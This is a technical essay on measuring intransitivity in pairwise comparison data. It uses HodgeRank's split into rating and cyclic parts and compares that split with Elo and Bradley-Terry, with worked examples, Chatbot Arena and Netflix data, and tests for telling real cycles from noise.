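For this kind of data, the cyclic share and the number of cycles carry the same information. With log-odds, the share also depends on how lopsided the results are and on who takes part. In the example above, removing D raises the share from 20 to 100 percent.

### Two kinds of rating

HodgeRank and Bradley-Terry ratings agree if the table is additive. Otherwise they usually differ, even when every pair has played equally often. Both require the errors in each row to cancel, but they measure the errors on different scales:

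| Method | Condition for every agent i |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, Elo | observed and predicted win rates have the same sum |
| HodgeRank | observed and predicted log-odds have the same sum |

A player who improves from 50 to 59 percent against one opponent gains 0.09 in total wins, and so does a player who improves from 90 to 99 percent. In log-odds, the first gains about 0.36 and the second about 2.4, so HodgeRank gives more weight to very lopsided results.

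This can change the order. Suppose that player 1 beats player 2 in 60 percent of games and player 3 in 75 percent, while player 2 beats player 3 in 90 percent. With player 3 at zero, and HodgeRank's ratings converted to Elo's scale, the ratings to the nearest 5 points are:

| | Total of win rates | Elo | Sum of log-odds | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1.35 | 275 | 1.50 | 280 |
| Player 2 | 1.30 | 265 | 1.79 | 295 |
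| Player 3 | 0.35 | 0 | -3.30 | 0 |

Player 1 is the Condorcet winner, and Elo ranks player 1 first, but HodgeRank does not. With three players and a transitive table, HodgeRank misplaces the best player whenever Elo does, and sometimes when Elo doesn't. HodgeRank measures how well ratings fit, but it does not fix Elo's ranking problems.

Copying an agent also changes the row averages. With a second copy of C in the earlier cycle of 99 percent favourites, Elo rated B about 180 points above A, while the row averages put B about 400 points above A.

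*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* concludes from the difference in scales that an ordinary fit of ratings recovers the rating part if the schedule is complete and balanced and each comparison yields a margin, such as a difference between scores. If each comparison yields only a win or a loss, a balanced schedule no longer guarantees that the Bradley-Terry fit finds the rating part. The remainder after subtracting a Bradley-Terry fit from the log-odds can therefore still contain some rating differences. To measure the cyclic part, an evaluator should compute the row averages separately, even if the leaderboard uses Bradley-Terry ratings.

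Log-odds are very sensitive to single games when a win rate is close to 0 or 1. If an agent wins 98 of 100 games, one more win in place of a loss raises its log-odds by 0.7, and a perfect record makes them infinite. In the table of Go programs that Balduzzi and colleagues discuss, for example, one version of AlphaGo has a win rate of 1.0 against Zen. Elo can use this entry unchanged, but HodgeRank needs either a different scale or an adjustment that moves extreme win rates away from 0 and 1.

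One alternative is the difference p_ij - p_ji, which is always between -1 and 1. On this scale, HodgeRank orders the agents of a balanced round robin by their average win rate, as Elo does. If the comparisons come from voters who each rank all the candidates, the order is also that of the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each position on a ballot. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda count ensures only that a Condorcet winner ranks above a Condorcet loser, a candidate that loses to everybody. The Kemeny rule, which looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, always puts a Condorcet winner first. But finding that order is NP-hard and in practice becomes infeasible to do exactly as the number of candidates grows, whereas HodgeRank only has to solve a set of linear equations.

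### Unplayed pairs and uneven schedules

Row averages no longer work when some pairs have not played. Suppose A never meets D in the worked example. A's win over B and loss to C average zero. B and C have higher averages because they still have their wins over D, so A would rank below them only because it missed an easy game.

The least-squares fit avoids this by taking the opponents' ratings into account. Give each pair a weight w_ij, such as the number of games it has played, with zero for pairs that have never met. HodgeRank then minimises

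the sum over pairs of w_ij (X_ij - (r_i - r_j))².

Setting the slopes to zero gives, for every agent i,

the sum over j of w_ij (r_i - r_j) = the sum over j of w_ij X_ij.

Agent i's rating is the weighted average of r_j + X_ij over its opponents, where r_j is the opponent's rating and X_ij is i's advantage over that opponent. Each sum is an estimate of i's strength. In the example without A's game against D, the ratings are again 0.5 for A, B and C and -1.5 for D.

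In matrix form, the equations read

L r = d,

where d contains the weighted row sums of X. L is the weighted Laplacian of the graph. Its diagonal entry for agent i is the total weight of i's pairs, and its other entries are -w_ij. L has no ordinary inverse, because adding a constant to every rating changes nothing. The Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse L⁺ picks the solution whose ratings add up to zero, provided that the games connect all the agents:

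r = L⁺ d.

Solving this takes at most on the order of n³ steps. The remainder is still orthogonal to every table of rating differences, but only if we weight each pair's product by w_ij. So when the table isn't additive, the ratings and the cyclic share depend on the schedule.

Missing games also create a third part. Suppose four agents play in a ring: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with log-odds of 1. A and C never meet, and neither do B and D. Every agent has one win and one equal loss, so all four ratings are zero and the entire table is cyclic. Yet the graph contains no triangle, so there is no curl to reveal the cycle. Jiang and colleagues call such a pattern harmonic. It is consistent round every triangle whose three pairs have all played, but not round some longer loop. On an incomplete graph,

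X = rating part + curl part + harmonic part,

and all three parts are orthogonal to one another. The last two together form the cyclic part.

The harmonic part can be nonzero only if some pairs have not played each other. Suppose A and C now play, and let x be the log-odds that A beats C. This creates two triangles. The curl of A, B and C is 2 - x, and the curl of A, C and D is 2 + x. These add up to 4, the sum round the whole ring, so at least one is nonzero whatever the value of x. The new game therefore makes the cycle detectable from triangles. In a full round robin, any loop can be divided into triangles, so the harmonic part is always zero.

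Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl part with a small harmonic part roughly means that the order of neighbours in the ranking is unreliable while the order of distant items is sound. Their example is a panel of gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This reading fails for complete tables, because their harmonic part is zero by construction, even if the bottom agent beats the top one. To find out whether cycles connect distant ranks, an evaluator has to look at the cyclic part of those pairs.

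Strang and colleagues see no fundamental difference between cycles of three and longer ones, so they define curl over loops of any length, which merges the harmonic part into the cyclic part. That seems better for measuring intransitivity, because the split between the harmonic part and the rest of the cyclic part depends on which games took place. A separate harmonic part is still useful for planning, since it shows loops that further games could break up. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* avoids a harmonic part by including log-odds for every pair, played or not, which makes the underlying graph complete. The model's assumptions must then make up for the missing games.

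### Films and currencies

Jiang and colleagues tried HodgeRank on film ratings that Netflix released for a prediction contest. About 480,000 customers rated some 17,000 films over 74 months. Roughly 99 percent of the possible customer-film ratings were missing, but only 0.22 percent of film pairs lacked a comparison. Even very sparse ratings can give a nearly complete table of pairs.

For the test they chose six films whose average scores had drifted up or down over the years. To limit the effect of the drift, they compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. They built three tables from these comparisons: the average difference between the scores, the average logarithm of their ratio, and the share of customers who preferred the first film minus the share who preferred the second. They call the third a binary comparison. It uses differences between probabilities,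 so its ratings are not in log-odds:

| Film | HodgeRank rating from binary comparisons | Critics' score |
|---|---|---|
| *Shakespeare in Love* | 0.138 | 85 |
| *October Sky* | 0.111 | 76 |
| *Witness* | 0.107 | 77 |
| *Interview with the Vampire* | -0.012 | 65 |
| *Dune* | -0.092 | 44 |
| *The Waterboy* | -0.252 | 66 |

The cyclicity ratio was 0.30 percent for binary comparisons, 0.77 percent for score differences and 1.15 percent for score ratios. Almost everything in all three tables fits a rating. (The preprint that Jiang and colleagues posted in 2008 omits the percent sign, which makes 0.30 look like a substantial share and 1.15 like an impossible one.)

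Even when the totals are this small, the cyclic part can be large for one pair. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues divide the curl of a triangle by three times the rating gap between two of its members. They use three because a lone triangle spreads its curl equally over its three pairs. If the result is above 1 in absolute value, the cycle affects the pair more than the ratings do. Only two triangles exceeded 1, with values of 3.6 and 4.1. Both contained *Witness* and *October Sky*, plus either *The Waterboy* or *Interview with the Vampire*.

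These values look large mainly because the two films' ratings are so close. The gap is about 0.004, so the curls are only around 0.04 to 0.05, which is small compared with the 0.39 between the top and bottom films. *Witness* and *October Sky* are best treated as practically tied. Their order changed with the method, as binary comparisons put *October Sky* ahead, while score differences and score ratios put *Witness* ahead.

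Jiang and colleagues regard binary comparisons as the best of the three because their cyclicity ratio is lowest. But the ranking from score differences is closer to the critics' scores, which the paper uses as an outside reference. It disagrees with the critics on two of the fifteen pairs of films, while the binary ranking disagrees on three. Six hand-picked films aren't enough to show which method is better, but they illustrate that a low cyclic share means only that a table is internally consistent. The ranking may still be a poor guide to anything outside the table.

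Exchange rates are an example with no cyclic part. Let a_ij be the number of units of currency j that one unit of currency i buys, and let X_ij = log a_ij. If each currency has a single value, then X_ij is the difference between the logarithms of the two currencies' values, like a difference between ratings. A nonzero curl would allow a trader to make money by changing one currency into a second, then a third, and back into the first.

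Jiang and colleagues took the exchange rates between seven currencies from Yahoo's currency converter on 6 November 2007. One US dollar bought 0.6869 euros, one euro bought 0.6974 pounds, and one pound bought 2.0875 dollars. The product of these rates is 1.000, so the round trip gains nothing. No other three-currency loop gained anything, and because every currency could be exchanged for every other, neither did any longer loop. HodgeRank's seven values reproduced the whole table. For example, the pound's value was 3.5691 and the dollar's was 1.7097, a ratio of 2.088. The converter may well calculate its rates from a common base, which would make them consistent automatically, so the example is better as a check on the method than as evidence about currency markets.

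### Agents and tasks

Many evaluations have no matches between agents. They give each agent a score on each of several tasks, and Balduzzi and colleagues show that the same split applies. Let S be a table with m agents as rows and n tasks as columns, after subtracting the overall mean from every score. Then

- the skill s_i of agent i is its average score over the n tasks, and
- the difficulty d_j of task j is minus the average score of the m agents on it.

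(The paper prints the divisors m and n the wrong way round.) Each score becomes

S_ij = s_i - d_j + remainder.

Balduzzi and colleagues treat tasks as additional players and an agent's score on a task as its advantage in a match against that task. Skill and difficulty then take the place of ratings. Matches pair agents only with tasks, so the graph contains no triangles and the whole remainder would be harmonic. They fill in the missing matches with the differences in average skill between agents and in average difficulty between tasks. In the completed table, every curl is zero exactly when skill and difficulty explain all the scores.

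Here is a small example with invented scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 5 |
| Agent B | 60 | 60 | 60 | -5 |
| Average | 75 | 55 | 65 | |
| Difficulty | -10 | 10 | | |

Skill and difficulty predict 80 and 60 for A, and 70 and 50 for B. The errors are 10 and -10 for A, and -10 and 10 for B. They again sum to zero in every row, and here they also do so in every column. The squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 900, of which skill accounts for 100, difficulty for 400 and the errors for 400. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance.

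The remainder here reflects specialisation, not the cycles it would reflect in a tournament. A is better at task 1 and B is better at task 2, which an average cannot express. The remainder is 44 percent of the total, but that total includes difficulty, which affects both agents equally and is irrelevant to comparing them. Of the 500 units that concern differences between the agents, the remainder makes up 80 percent. If a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks, skill and difficulty together can therefore appear to summarise the results very well, even when the skill scores explain little about which agent does better on which task.

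## What does the size of the cyclic part mean?

A cyclic share of 20 percent, as in the example with A, B, C and D, doesn't mean that a fifth of the games or triangles form cycles. A table can have a large cyclic share and no cycle, or a small share and a strong cycle. The share also depends on the scale of the results and on which agents take part.

### Large shares without cycles, and cycles with small shares

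Take the transitive table from Strang and colleagues in which A beats B and B beats C 99 percent of the time, while A beats C only 51 percent of the time. The log-odds are 4.60, 4.60 and 0.04, so the curl is about 9.15. With three agents, the squared size of the cyclic part is a third of the squared curl:

cyclic share = (9.15² / 3) / (4.60² + 4.60² + 0.04²) = 27.9 / 42.2 = 66 percent.

The order A, B, C correctly predicts the favourite in every pair, yet two thirds of the table is cyclic. If the odds of A beating B and B beating C multiplied, A would be a 9,801 to 1 favourite over C, but A's actual odds are 51 to 49.

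Suppose A beats B 99 percent of the time, B beats C 51 percent, and C beats A 51 percent. This is a true cycle, but its cyclic share is only 35 percent.

With three agents, a transitive table has a cyclic share of at most two thirds, and a table with a cycle has a share of at least one third. In a transitive table, the curl is the sum of two log-odds minus the third, so the share is largest when the third is zero and the other two are equal. In a cycle, the curl is the sum of all three, and the share is smallest when one is much larger than the other two. Between these limits, you can't tell from the share alone whether there is a cycle. Strang and colleagues plotted 10,000 random three-agent tables by the sizes of their rating and cyclic parts, and found that the boundary between transitive and intransitive tables is a wedge rather than a line.

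Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, distinguish cyclicality, which means that a table has a cyclic part, from intransitivity, which means that its favourites fit no order. Their example combines equally spaced ratings with a cycle. In log-odds, A beats B by s + t, B beats C by s + t, and A beats C by 2s - t, where s is the strength of the rating part and t that of the cycle. The cyclic share is t²/(2s² + t²). The table is strongly transitive if s > 2t, which means a share below 11 percent, and its favourites still fit an order if s > t/2, which means a share below 67 percent.

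If the cycle runs in the other direction, the order already breaks at 33 percent. The cycle then works against the favourites in A–B and B–C, whose rating gaps are only half as large as the gap between A and C. Here are the two directions at a share of 50 percent:

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | HodgeRank ratings | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C | 92% | 92% | 64% | 1, 0, -1 | 50% |
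| Cycle | 40% | 40% | 97% | 1, 0, -1 | 50% |

The ratings and the share are identical, but only one of the tables supports the ranking.

With more agents, the cyclic share can be arbitrarily small even when there is a cycle. In the four-agent example, if A, B and C beat D with log-odds of 4 instead of 2 (98 percent of the time instead of 88), the cyclic share falls from 20 to 6 percent, although the cycle among A, B and C is as strong as before.

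Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, instead want a split that depends on which player is favoured in each pairing. They observe that stretching or squeezing the entries of a table leaves every cycle unchanged, as long as larger advantages stay larger and no favourite changes. One can therefore squeeze the win margins until they are nearly equal, then compute Elo ratings from the result. They prove that if the table is transitive and has no ties, Elo recovers the true order after enough squeezing. This corrects the order in the three-player table with win rates of 0.55 and 0.95, where Elo had put player 2 above player 1.

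Their full method uses a neural network to learn how to rescale the entries. In principle, a transitive table then has no cyclic part, and a table with a cycle through all its agents has no rating part. The cycle in the table above would therefore have no rating part, even though A beats C 97 percent of the time. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants to know whether an order exists. The cyclic share is more useful for judging how well ratings reproduce the win rates, which depends on the sizes of the advantages as well as their directions.

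### The scale of the results

Many analyses use the win margin p_ij - p_ji, which equals 2p_ij - 1, in place of log-odds. Others record only who is favoured. The three scales give the four-agent example very different shares:

| Scale | Results within the cycle | Results against D | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| Win margin | 0.46 | 0.76 | 27% |
| Favourite only | 1 | 1 | 50% |

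Log-odds stretch lopsided results, so D's defeats count for more on that scale, and those are the results that ratings explain.

A table that is additive on one scale is usually not additive on another. If A beats B 80 percent of the time, the win margin is 0.6. If B beats C equally often, A's margin over C would have to be 1.2 for the margins to be additive, which would mean a win rate of 110 percent. Wide differences in strength therefore create a cyclic part on the margin scale even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true. For ten agents with equal rating gaps, where each beats the next 73 percent of the time, the cyclic share is zero in log-odds, 13 percent in win margins, and 27 percent if we record only which agent in each pair is the favourite.

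Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, give the smallest case of this effect. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, and each result counts as 1, ratings account for only 8/9 of the table. For n agents in perfect order, the cyclic share of such bare results is

(n - 2) / (3n),

which approaches one third as n grows. A flawless ranking of 59 agents would have a cyclic share of 32 percent.

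Log-odds are the natural scale for testing Elo ratings, but they are infinite when a win rate is 0 or 1. Strang and colleagues assume such win rates don't occur, but real records contain many.

Win margins avoid the problem. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) runs HodgeRank on these margins, calculated as wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties. In an example from Luo and Liu, five agents play in eight pairs, and the higher-placed agent in each pair wins both games. Bradley-Terry has no finite best-fitting ratings for these records, but least squares on the raw results gives finite ratings between -0.80 and 0.65, which account for 86 percent of the table.

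Another common remedy keeps the log-odds but adds half a win to each side of every record. A record of 10–0 becomes log(10.5/0.5), or about 3.0, and 100–0 becomes 5.3. The number of games now affects the cyclic share. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 10–0, the share is 11 percent. If A instead beats C by 100–0, the share is 0.4 percent, although every observed win rate is still 100 percent. Adding a full win instead of half a win would change the figures.

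Jiang and colleagues choose a scale according to how well it suits the data. They list log-odds as one of four possible scales, but they left it out of their film test because it gave poor results and they saw no evidence that a logarithmic scale was relevant to film scores. However, if someone picks the scale with the lowest cyclic share, the low share is partly a result of that choice.

### The agents and their weights

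Removing D from the four-agent example raised the cyclic share to 100 percent. Adding a second copy of D instead lowers the share from 20 to 11 percent, and with ten copies in total it is 2.4 percent. The squared size of the cyclic part is 3 in all these tables, but each copy of D adds 12 to the squared size of the rating part, because A, B and C all beat it with log-odds of 2. Adding a second copy of A to the original four agents raises the share slightly, to 22 percent.

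An evaluator can therefore make a leaderboard look almost perfectly additive by including enough weak baselines. The ratings then describe most of the larger table, but they separate the strong agents no better than before. For a decision among the top ten agents, the cyclic share computed from those ten alone is more relevant.

Weights have a similar effect. Luo and Liu studied 22,998 votes from Chatbot Arena on 20 models, and kept the votes in each language separate. One comparison involved two models, oasst-pythia-12b and dolly-v2-12b, with 164 votes in nine languages. The first model won 109 of them. Luo and Liu fitted one rating gap to the margins in all nine languages and measured how much of the squared margins it explained. They did the same for a group of eight models related to LLaMA, with 2,684 votes:

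| | Rating share, each vote counts equally | Rating share, each language counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia-based models | 75.8% | 7.0% |
| LLaMA group | 79.8% | 49.0% |

The same votes thus give an unexplained share of either 24 or 93 percent for the two Pythia-based models. This share reflects languages that favour different models or favour the same model by different margins. It can't reflect a cycle, because two models can't form one. If we pooled the languages first, there would be a single margin, and one rating gap would explain all of it. So the unexplained share also depends on whether a table has one entry for each pair or several.

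### Triangle counts, reversals and prediction errors

There is a quick way to compute Kendall and Babington Smith's count of cyclic triangles, also known as circular triads. In every transitive triangle, exactly one agent beats both others. An agent that is favoured against w_i opponents does this in w_i(w_i - 1)/2 triangles, so

number of circular triads = n(n - 1)(n - 2)/6 - the sum over agents of w_i(w_i - 1)/2.

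In the four-agent example, A, B and C are each favoured against two opponents and D against none. Three of the four triangles are therefore transitive, and 4 - 3 = 1 is circular.

This formula, like the version with squared row sums in the previous section, requires every pair to have a favourite. For such bare results, the number c of circular triads also fixes the cyclic share:

cyclic share = (n - 2)/(3n) + 16c / (n²(n - 1)).

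Luo and Liu point out that this exact link generally does not hold if pairs are missing, results differ in size or weight, or repeated games count separately.

Slater's index is the smallest number of results that one would have to reverse to get a perfect order. It can rank tables differently from the triad count. If ten agents are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, each of the eight agents in between forms a circular triad with those two, but reversing one result repairs the whole table. If instead the first three agents form a cycle, as do the next three and the three after that, and all other results follow the order, there are only three circular triads, but removing them takes three reversals. The first table is therefore further from a perfect order by the triad count but closer to one by Slater's index.

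Slater's index is easy to interpret because it is the smallest number of upsets any ranking can have, but it is hard to compute. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, describe the task as a minimum feedback arc set problem, which means finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle in a graph. The problem is NP-hard even when every pair has played exactly once. Approximation methods can get as close to the minimum as one likes in polynomial time, though the time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

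Cycles that have no pair in common give a lower bound on the number of reversals needed, because each cycle needs its own reversal. Song and colleagues study tournaments in which the best such bound always equals the true minimum, even when reversals are weighted differently. These are the tournaments that contain none of four small patterns. For them, the new algorithm finds the minimum exactly, in time that grows at most with the ninth power of the number of agents. Doubling the number of agents could multiply its running time by about 500, compared with at most about eight for the least-squares fit used to calculate the cyclic share.

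A more practical measure is the extra log loss from using ratings instead of the true win rates to predict games that played no part in the fit. With unlimited data and a balanced schedule, we can calculate it directly for tables with known win rates:

| Table | Cyclic share, log-odds | Circular triads | Slater's index | Extra log loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order with 99, 99 and 51% | 66% | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
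| Cycle with 51% favourites | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Cycle with 99% favourites | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| A, B, C and D | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.055 |

Ratings predict results much better in the 51 percent cycle than in the perfectly ordered table, even though the cycle has a cyclic share of 100 percent. In the cycle, they predict an even match for every pair, which is almost right, so the extra loss from using ratings instead of the true win rates is negligible. In the ordered table, they predict 68, 68 and 82 percent where the true win rates are 99, 99 and 51 percent, and the extra loss is nearly half the loss of a coin toss.

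Evaluators don't know the true win rates, so they have to compare the ratings with a richer model, which may predict badly when records are sparse. A small difference in held-out loss between the two may mean that the cyclic part is small, that there were too few games to learn it, or that the richer model can't represent it.

### How large a cyclic part to expect

Strang and colleagues also asked what determines the size of the cyclic part. They assume that each agent has a set of traits, drawn at random from the same distribution, and that the traits of two agents determine their log-odds. Who plays whom must not depend on the traits, which rules out matchmaking by skill. Three quantities then matter besides the overall spread of the log-odds:

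- n, the number of agents,
- E, the number of pairs that play, and
- ρ, the correlation between A's log-odds against B and A's log-odds against C, for randomly drawn A, B and C.

Write σ² for the variance of the log-odds between two random agents. The expected squared sizes are

cyclic part: σ² (1 - 2ρ)(E - n + 1)

rating part: σ² [(n - 1) + 2ρ(E - n + 1)].

They add up to σ²E. In a full round robin, the expected cyclic part divided by the expected total is

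(1 - 2ρ)(1 - 2/n).

The correlation ρ measures how consistently agents perform against different opponents. If strong agents do well against everybody, A's result against B predicts A's result against C well, and ρ is high. ρ can't exceed 1/2, because each result also depends on the opponent. When a single skill determines every result, half of the variance comes from A's skill and half from the opponent's. A's results against B and C share only A's half, so ρ = 1/2. The cyclic part is zero in this case.

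At the other extreme, suppose that each agent picks rock, paper or scissors at random and always plays it. Each choice does equally well on average, so ρ = 0. With three agents, by the formula, a third of the expected total is cyclic. The table is entirely cyclic in the 6 of 27 possible line-ups where all three choices appear. In the other 21, at least two agents made the same choice, and ratings fit the table perfectly. The theorem therefore gives averages over many populations, and a single small population can be far from them.

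The number of pairs matters because the ratings have only n - 1 free numbers to fit E results. For 59 agents with ρ = 0.4, the expected cyclic part is 10 percent of the total if each agent plays 4 opponents, 16 percent if each plays 10, and 19 percent in a full round robin, even though the agents are equally consistent in all three cases. A low cyclic share on a sparse schedule is therefore weaker evidence for a single strength than the same share in a full round robin.

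Strang and colleagues illustrate the role of traits with two invented contests. In one, competitors press their advantages, and the trait with the largest difference decides the result. In the other, which they call a fair fight, the trait with the smallest difference decides. Here are three athletes to show how the rules work:

| | Speed | Strength | Stamina |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
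| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the log-odds of winning equal the difference in the attribute that decides the match. For agents A, B and C, the table is purely cyclic whether the largest or the smallest difference decides. If the largest decides, A beats B on speed, B beats C on strength and C beats A on stamina, each with log-odds of 2. If the smallest decides, all three results reverse and the log-odds are 1.

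If A's speed rises to 6 and the largest difference decides each contest, A beats B by 6 and C by 5, and the cyclic share drops from 100 to 5 percent. One outstanding trait is enough to make A's results consistent. When the smallest difference decides, the increase changes nothing, because A's speed never determines the result.

Strang and colleagues estimated the correlation ρ for both contests with 1 to 25 traits, using a million random triples of competitors for each setting. The correlation fell as the number of traits grew, so the expected cyclic part increased. The correlation was higher when competitors could press their advantages, especially when the trait distribution often produced outliers. Uniformly distributed traits have an upper limit, so nobody can dominate through one extreme trait. Competitors then win by exploiting whatever their opponent is bad at, and with many traits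 the results become mostly cyclic.

The theorem also explains why the range of skill in a population matters so much. Suppose each agent has a skill and, independently, one of three equally common styles. The log-odds are the difference in skill, plus or minus 1 if the styles differ, as in rock-paper-scissors. The styles contribute a variance of 2/3. If skills have a standard deviation of 0.5, skill differences contribute a variance of 0.5, and with many agents about 57 percent of the expected total is cyclic. If the standard deviation is 2, skill differences contribute 8, and the cyclic part is about 8 percent. An elite league, where skills vary less, would therefore have a far more cyclic table than an open tournament with the same game and styles.

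### Making shares comparable

Even the name of the figure can mislead. Strang and colleagues normalise their measure by dividing the size of the cyclic part by the size of the table, without squaring either, so a cyclic share of 20 percent becomes 45 percent. Luo and Liu report the rating share, which would be 80 percent. A report that gives a cyclic share should therefore state:

- whether the sizes are squared, and which part is in the numerator;
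- the scale of the results, and any adjustment for win rates of 0 and 1;
- which agents took part, including weak baselines and near copies;
- which pairs played, how many games each pair played, and how the fit weighted them;
- whether each pair has one pooled result or separate results for languages, tasks or other conditions.

Reporting the typical size of the cyclic entries also helps, because the share does not show whether the results are strong or weak. In log-odds, the root-mean-square cyclic entry is 0.04 for the cycle of 51 percent favourites and 4.6 for the cycle of 99 percent favourites, although both have a share of 100 percent. For the four-agent example it is 0.7.

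## How can real cycles be told from noise and missing games?

Sampling error makes almost every observed table look partly cyclic. If ten equally strong agents play a balanced round robin, all 45 true log-odds are zero, but chance still gives most pairs a small lead. On average, the cyclic component accounts for 80 percent of the total squared size of these leads. An evaluator who looked only at the cyclic share would mistake this noise for real cycles.

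### Noise is mostly cyclic

The 80 percent comes from counting dimensions. Ratings for ten agents contain 9 free numbers, which leaves 36 of the table's 45 dimensions for the cyclic part. Independent errors of equal variance favour no direction, so each dimension gets the same expected amount of noise. Strang and colleagues show that

expected squared cyclic size = true squared cyclic size + v(E - n + 1),

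where n agents play in E pairs and v is the variance of each observed log-odds. In a full round robin, the cyclic fraction of the noise is (n - 2)/n. That is a third for three agents, half for four, and 97 percent for the 59 champions of *ArtifactArena*.

If a pair plays m games and one side wins each game with probability p, then v is about 1/(m p(1 - p)). For 40 games at even odds, v is 1/(40 × 0.25) = 0.1. The ten equal agents therefore show a spurious squared cyclic size of about 36 × 0.1 = 3.6, and another 0.9 of noise goes into the ratings.

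With 400 games per pair, both figures fall to a tenth, but the expected share is still 80 percent. More games reduce the spurious share only if the agents really differ in strength. Suppose the ten agents have equally spaced ratings, and each beats the next 55 percent of the time. The rating part then has a squared size of 33, and the true cyclic part is zero:

| Games per pair | Spurious cyclic size | Spurious cyclic share |
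|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.4 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 1% |

(The size at 40 games is above 3.6 because lopsided results have noisier log-odds.) A share of 11 percent would therefore be unremarkable at 40 games per pair but strong evidence of a cyclic part at 400.

### A test for the cyclic part

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for whether the remainder is larger than noise can explain. They assume that each comparison yields a margin, such as a difference in points. Let w_ij be the number of games between i and j, and ȳ_ij the average margin. After fitting ratings by weighted least squares, they compute

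R = the sum over pairs of w_ij (ȳ_ij - (r_i - r_j))².

Jiang and colleagues had already proposed this quantity as a certificate of reliability, but without a rule for how large is too large.

Suppose the true margins are additive and the errors of single games are independent and normal, with variance σ². An average over w_ij games has variance σ²/w_ij, so each pair would contribute σ² to R on average if the true ratings were known. Fitting the ratings removes n - 1 degrees of freedom, so R/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with E - n + 1 degrees of freedom, whatever the true ratings are. Its mean is E - n + 1, and its standard deviation is √(2(E - n + 1)). We can estimate σ² from how much repeated games between the same two agents vary, since a cycle shifts all of a pair's games equally. With many games per pair, the errors needn't be normal.

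In a balanced round robin with many agents, the average squared residual per pair approaches

true squared cyclic size per pair + σ²/m.

The second term is the noise floor. Adding agents doesn't lower it, but doubling the games per pair halves it. For log-odds, v replaces σ²/m.

Singh and Davidov compared R with two ways of counting cyclic triangles. They simulated 30 items with 10 comparisons per pair, and added two cycles, A-B-C and A-B-D. Power is the probability that a test at the 5 percent level rejects additivity:

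| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Kendall and Babington Smith's count of circular triads | 0.078 |
| Count of triangles whose curl differs significantly from zero | 0.496 |
| Weighted residual R | 0.818 |

The classical count is almost useless here, because its power is close to the 0.05 that a test ignoring the data would have. Thirty items form 4,060 triangles. If the items are otherwise evenly matched, about a quarter of these are circular by chance, with a standard deviation of about 28 across simulations, so two real cycles hardly change the count. The second test does better because it uses the size of the margins, but noise alone still produces about 200 significant triangles.

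R squares the deviations, so large ones count more. The two cycles both favour A over B, which shifts that pair's margin by 2 and the margins of four other pairs by 1. The squared shifts sum to 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, or 80 after multiplying by 10 comparisons. With errors of variance 1, noise contributes 406 to R on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. The cycles raise the expected value of R to 486, which is above the rejection threshold of about 454.

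### Cycles too weak to detect

Because we can subtract the average noise, a real cyclic part only has to exceed the fluctuations around that average. In a round robin, the squared cyclic size fluctuates by roughly n times v, while each extra cycle of limited strength adds only a limited amount. Singh and Davidov prove that if the number of games per pair stays fixed and the number of cyclic triangles grows more slowly than the number of agents, cycles become undetectable in large populations. A test of the whole table can therefore fail to detect a single rock-paper-scissors trio among hundreds of agents, even when the cycle is real and strong.

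With ten agents and 40 games per pair, R has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a lone three-agent cycle if the favourite in each of its pairs wins about 72 percent of the time. Testing only that triangle's curl would give the same chance with favourites that win about 63 percent of the time, but the evaluator has to choose the triangle before seeing the results. Ten agents form 120 triangles, and noise alone makes about six of them significant at the 5 percent level.

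If every pair plays only once, there are no repeated games from which to estimate σ², so noise and cycles look the same. Singh and Davidov solve this by assuming that the analyst can name a small group of suspect items and that all the others fit the ratings. They then estimate the noise from the residuals among those other items. In simulations with six suspects, where a random half of all pairs played once, the power was 0.55 with 30 items and 0.42 with 200. They acknowledge that finding the suspects may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

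Very uneven schedules cause a different problem, because pairs with few games add noise to R but little evidence. In another simulation, 30 items formed a chain whose neighbours met 20 times. One other pair met 20 times, another met 10 times, and the rest averaged two or three games. The one cyclic triangle consisted of pairs that had each met 20 times, yet R had a power of only 0.107. Summing the residuals over only the pairs with at least 10 games raised the power to 0.678. This works if the cycles lie among the well-tested pairs, and the analyst should choose the cut-off from the schedule before looking at the results. Moderate unevenness made almost no difference.

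### Nine basketball seasons

Singh and Davidov applied the residual test to nine NBA seasons, from 2015-16 to 2024-25, excluding 2019-20, which the pandemic disrupted. The test rejected additivity at the 5 percent level in every season. In five of them, none of 100,000 simulated values was as large as the observed one. The largest p-value was 0.045, in 2023-24, which would not be significant after a correction for running nine tests. The other eight seasons would still be significant, since their p-values were at most 0.00017.

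A rejection means the results did not come from fixed ratings plus independent errors of equal variance. Cycles are one possible reason, but the analysis also leaves out home advantage, injuries and changes in strength during a season, any of which could in principle produce a rejection.

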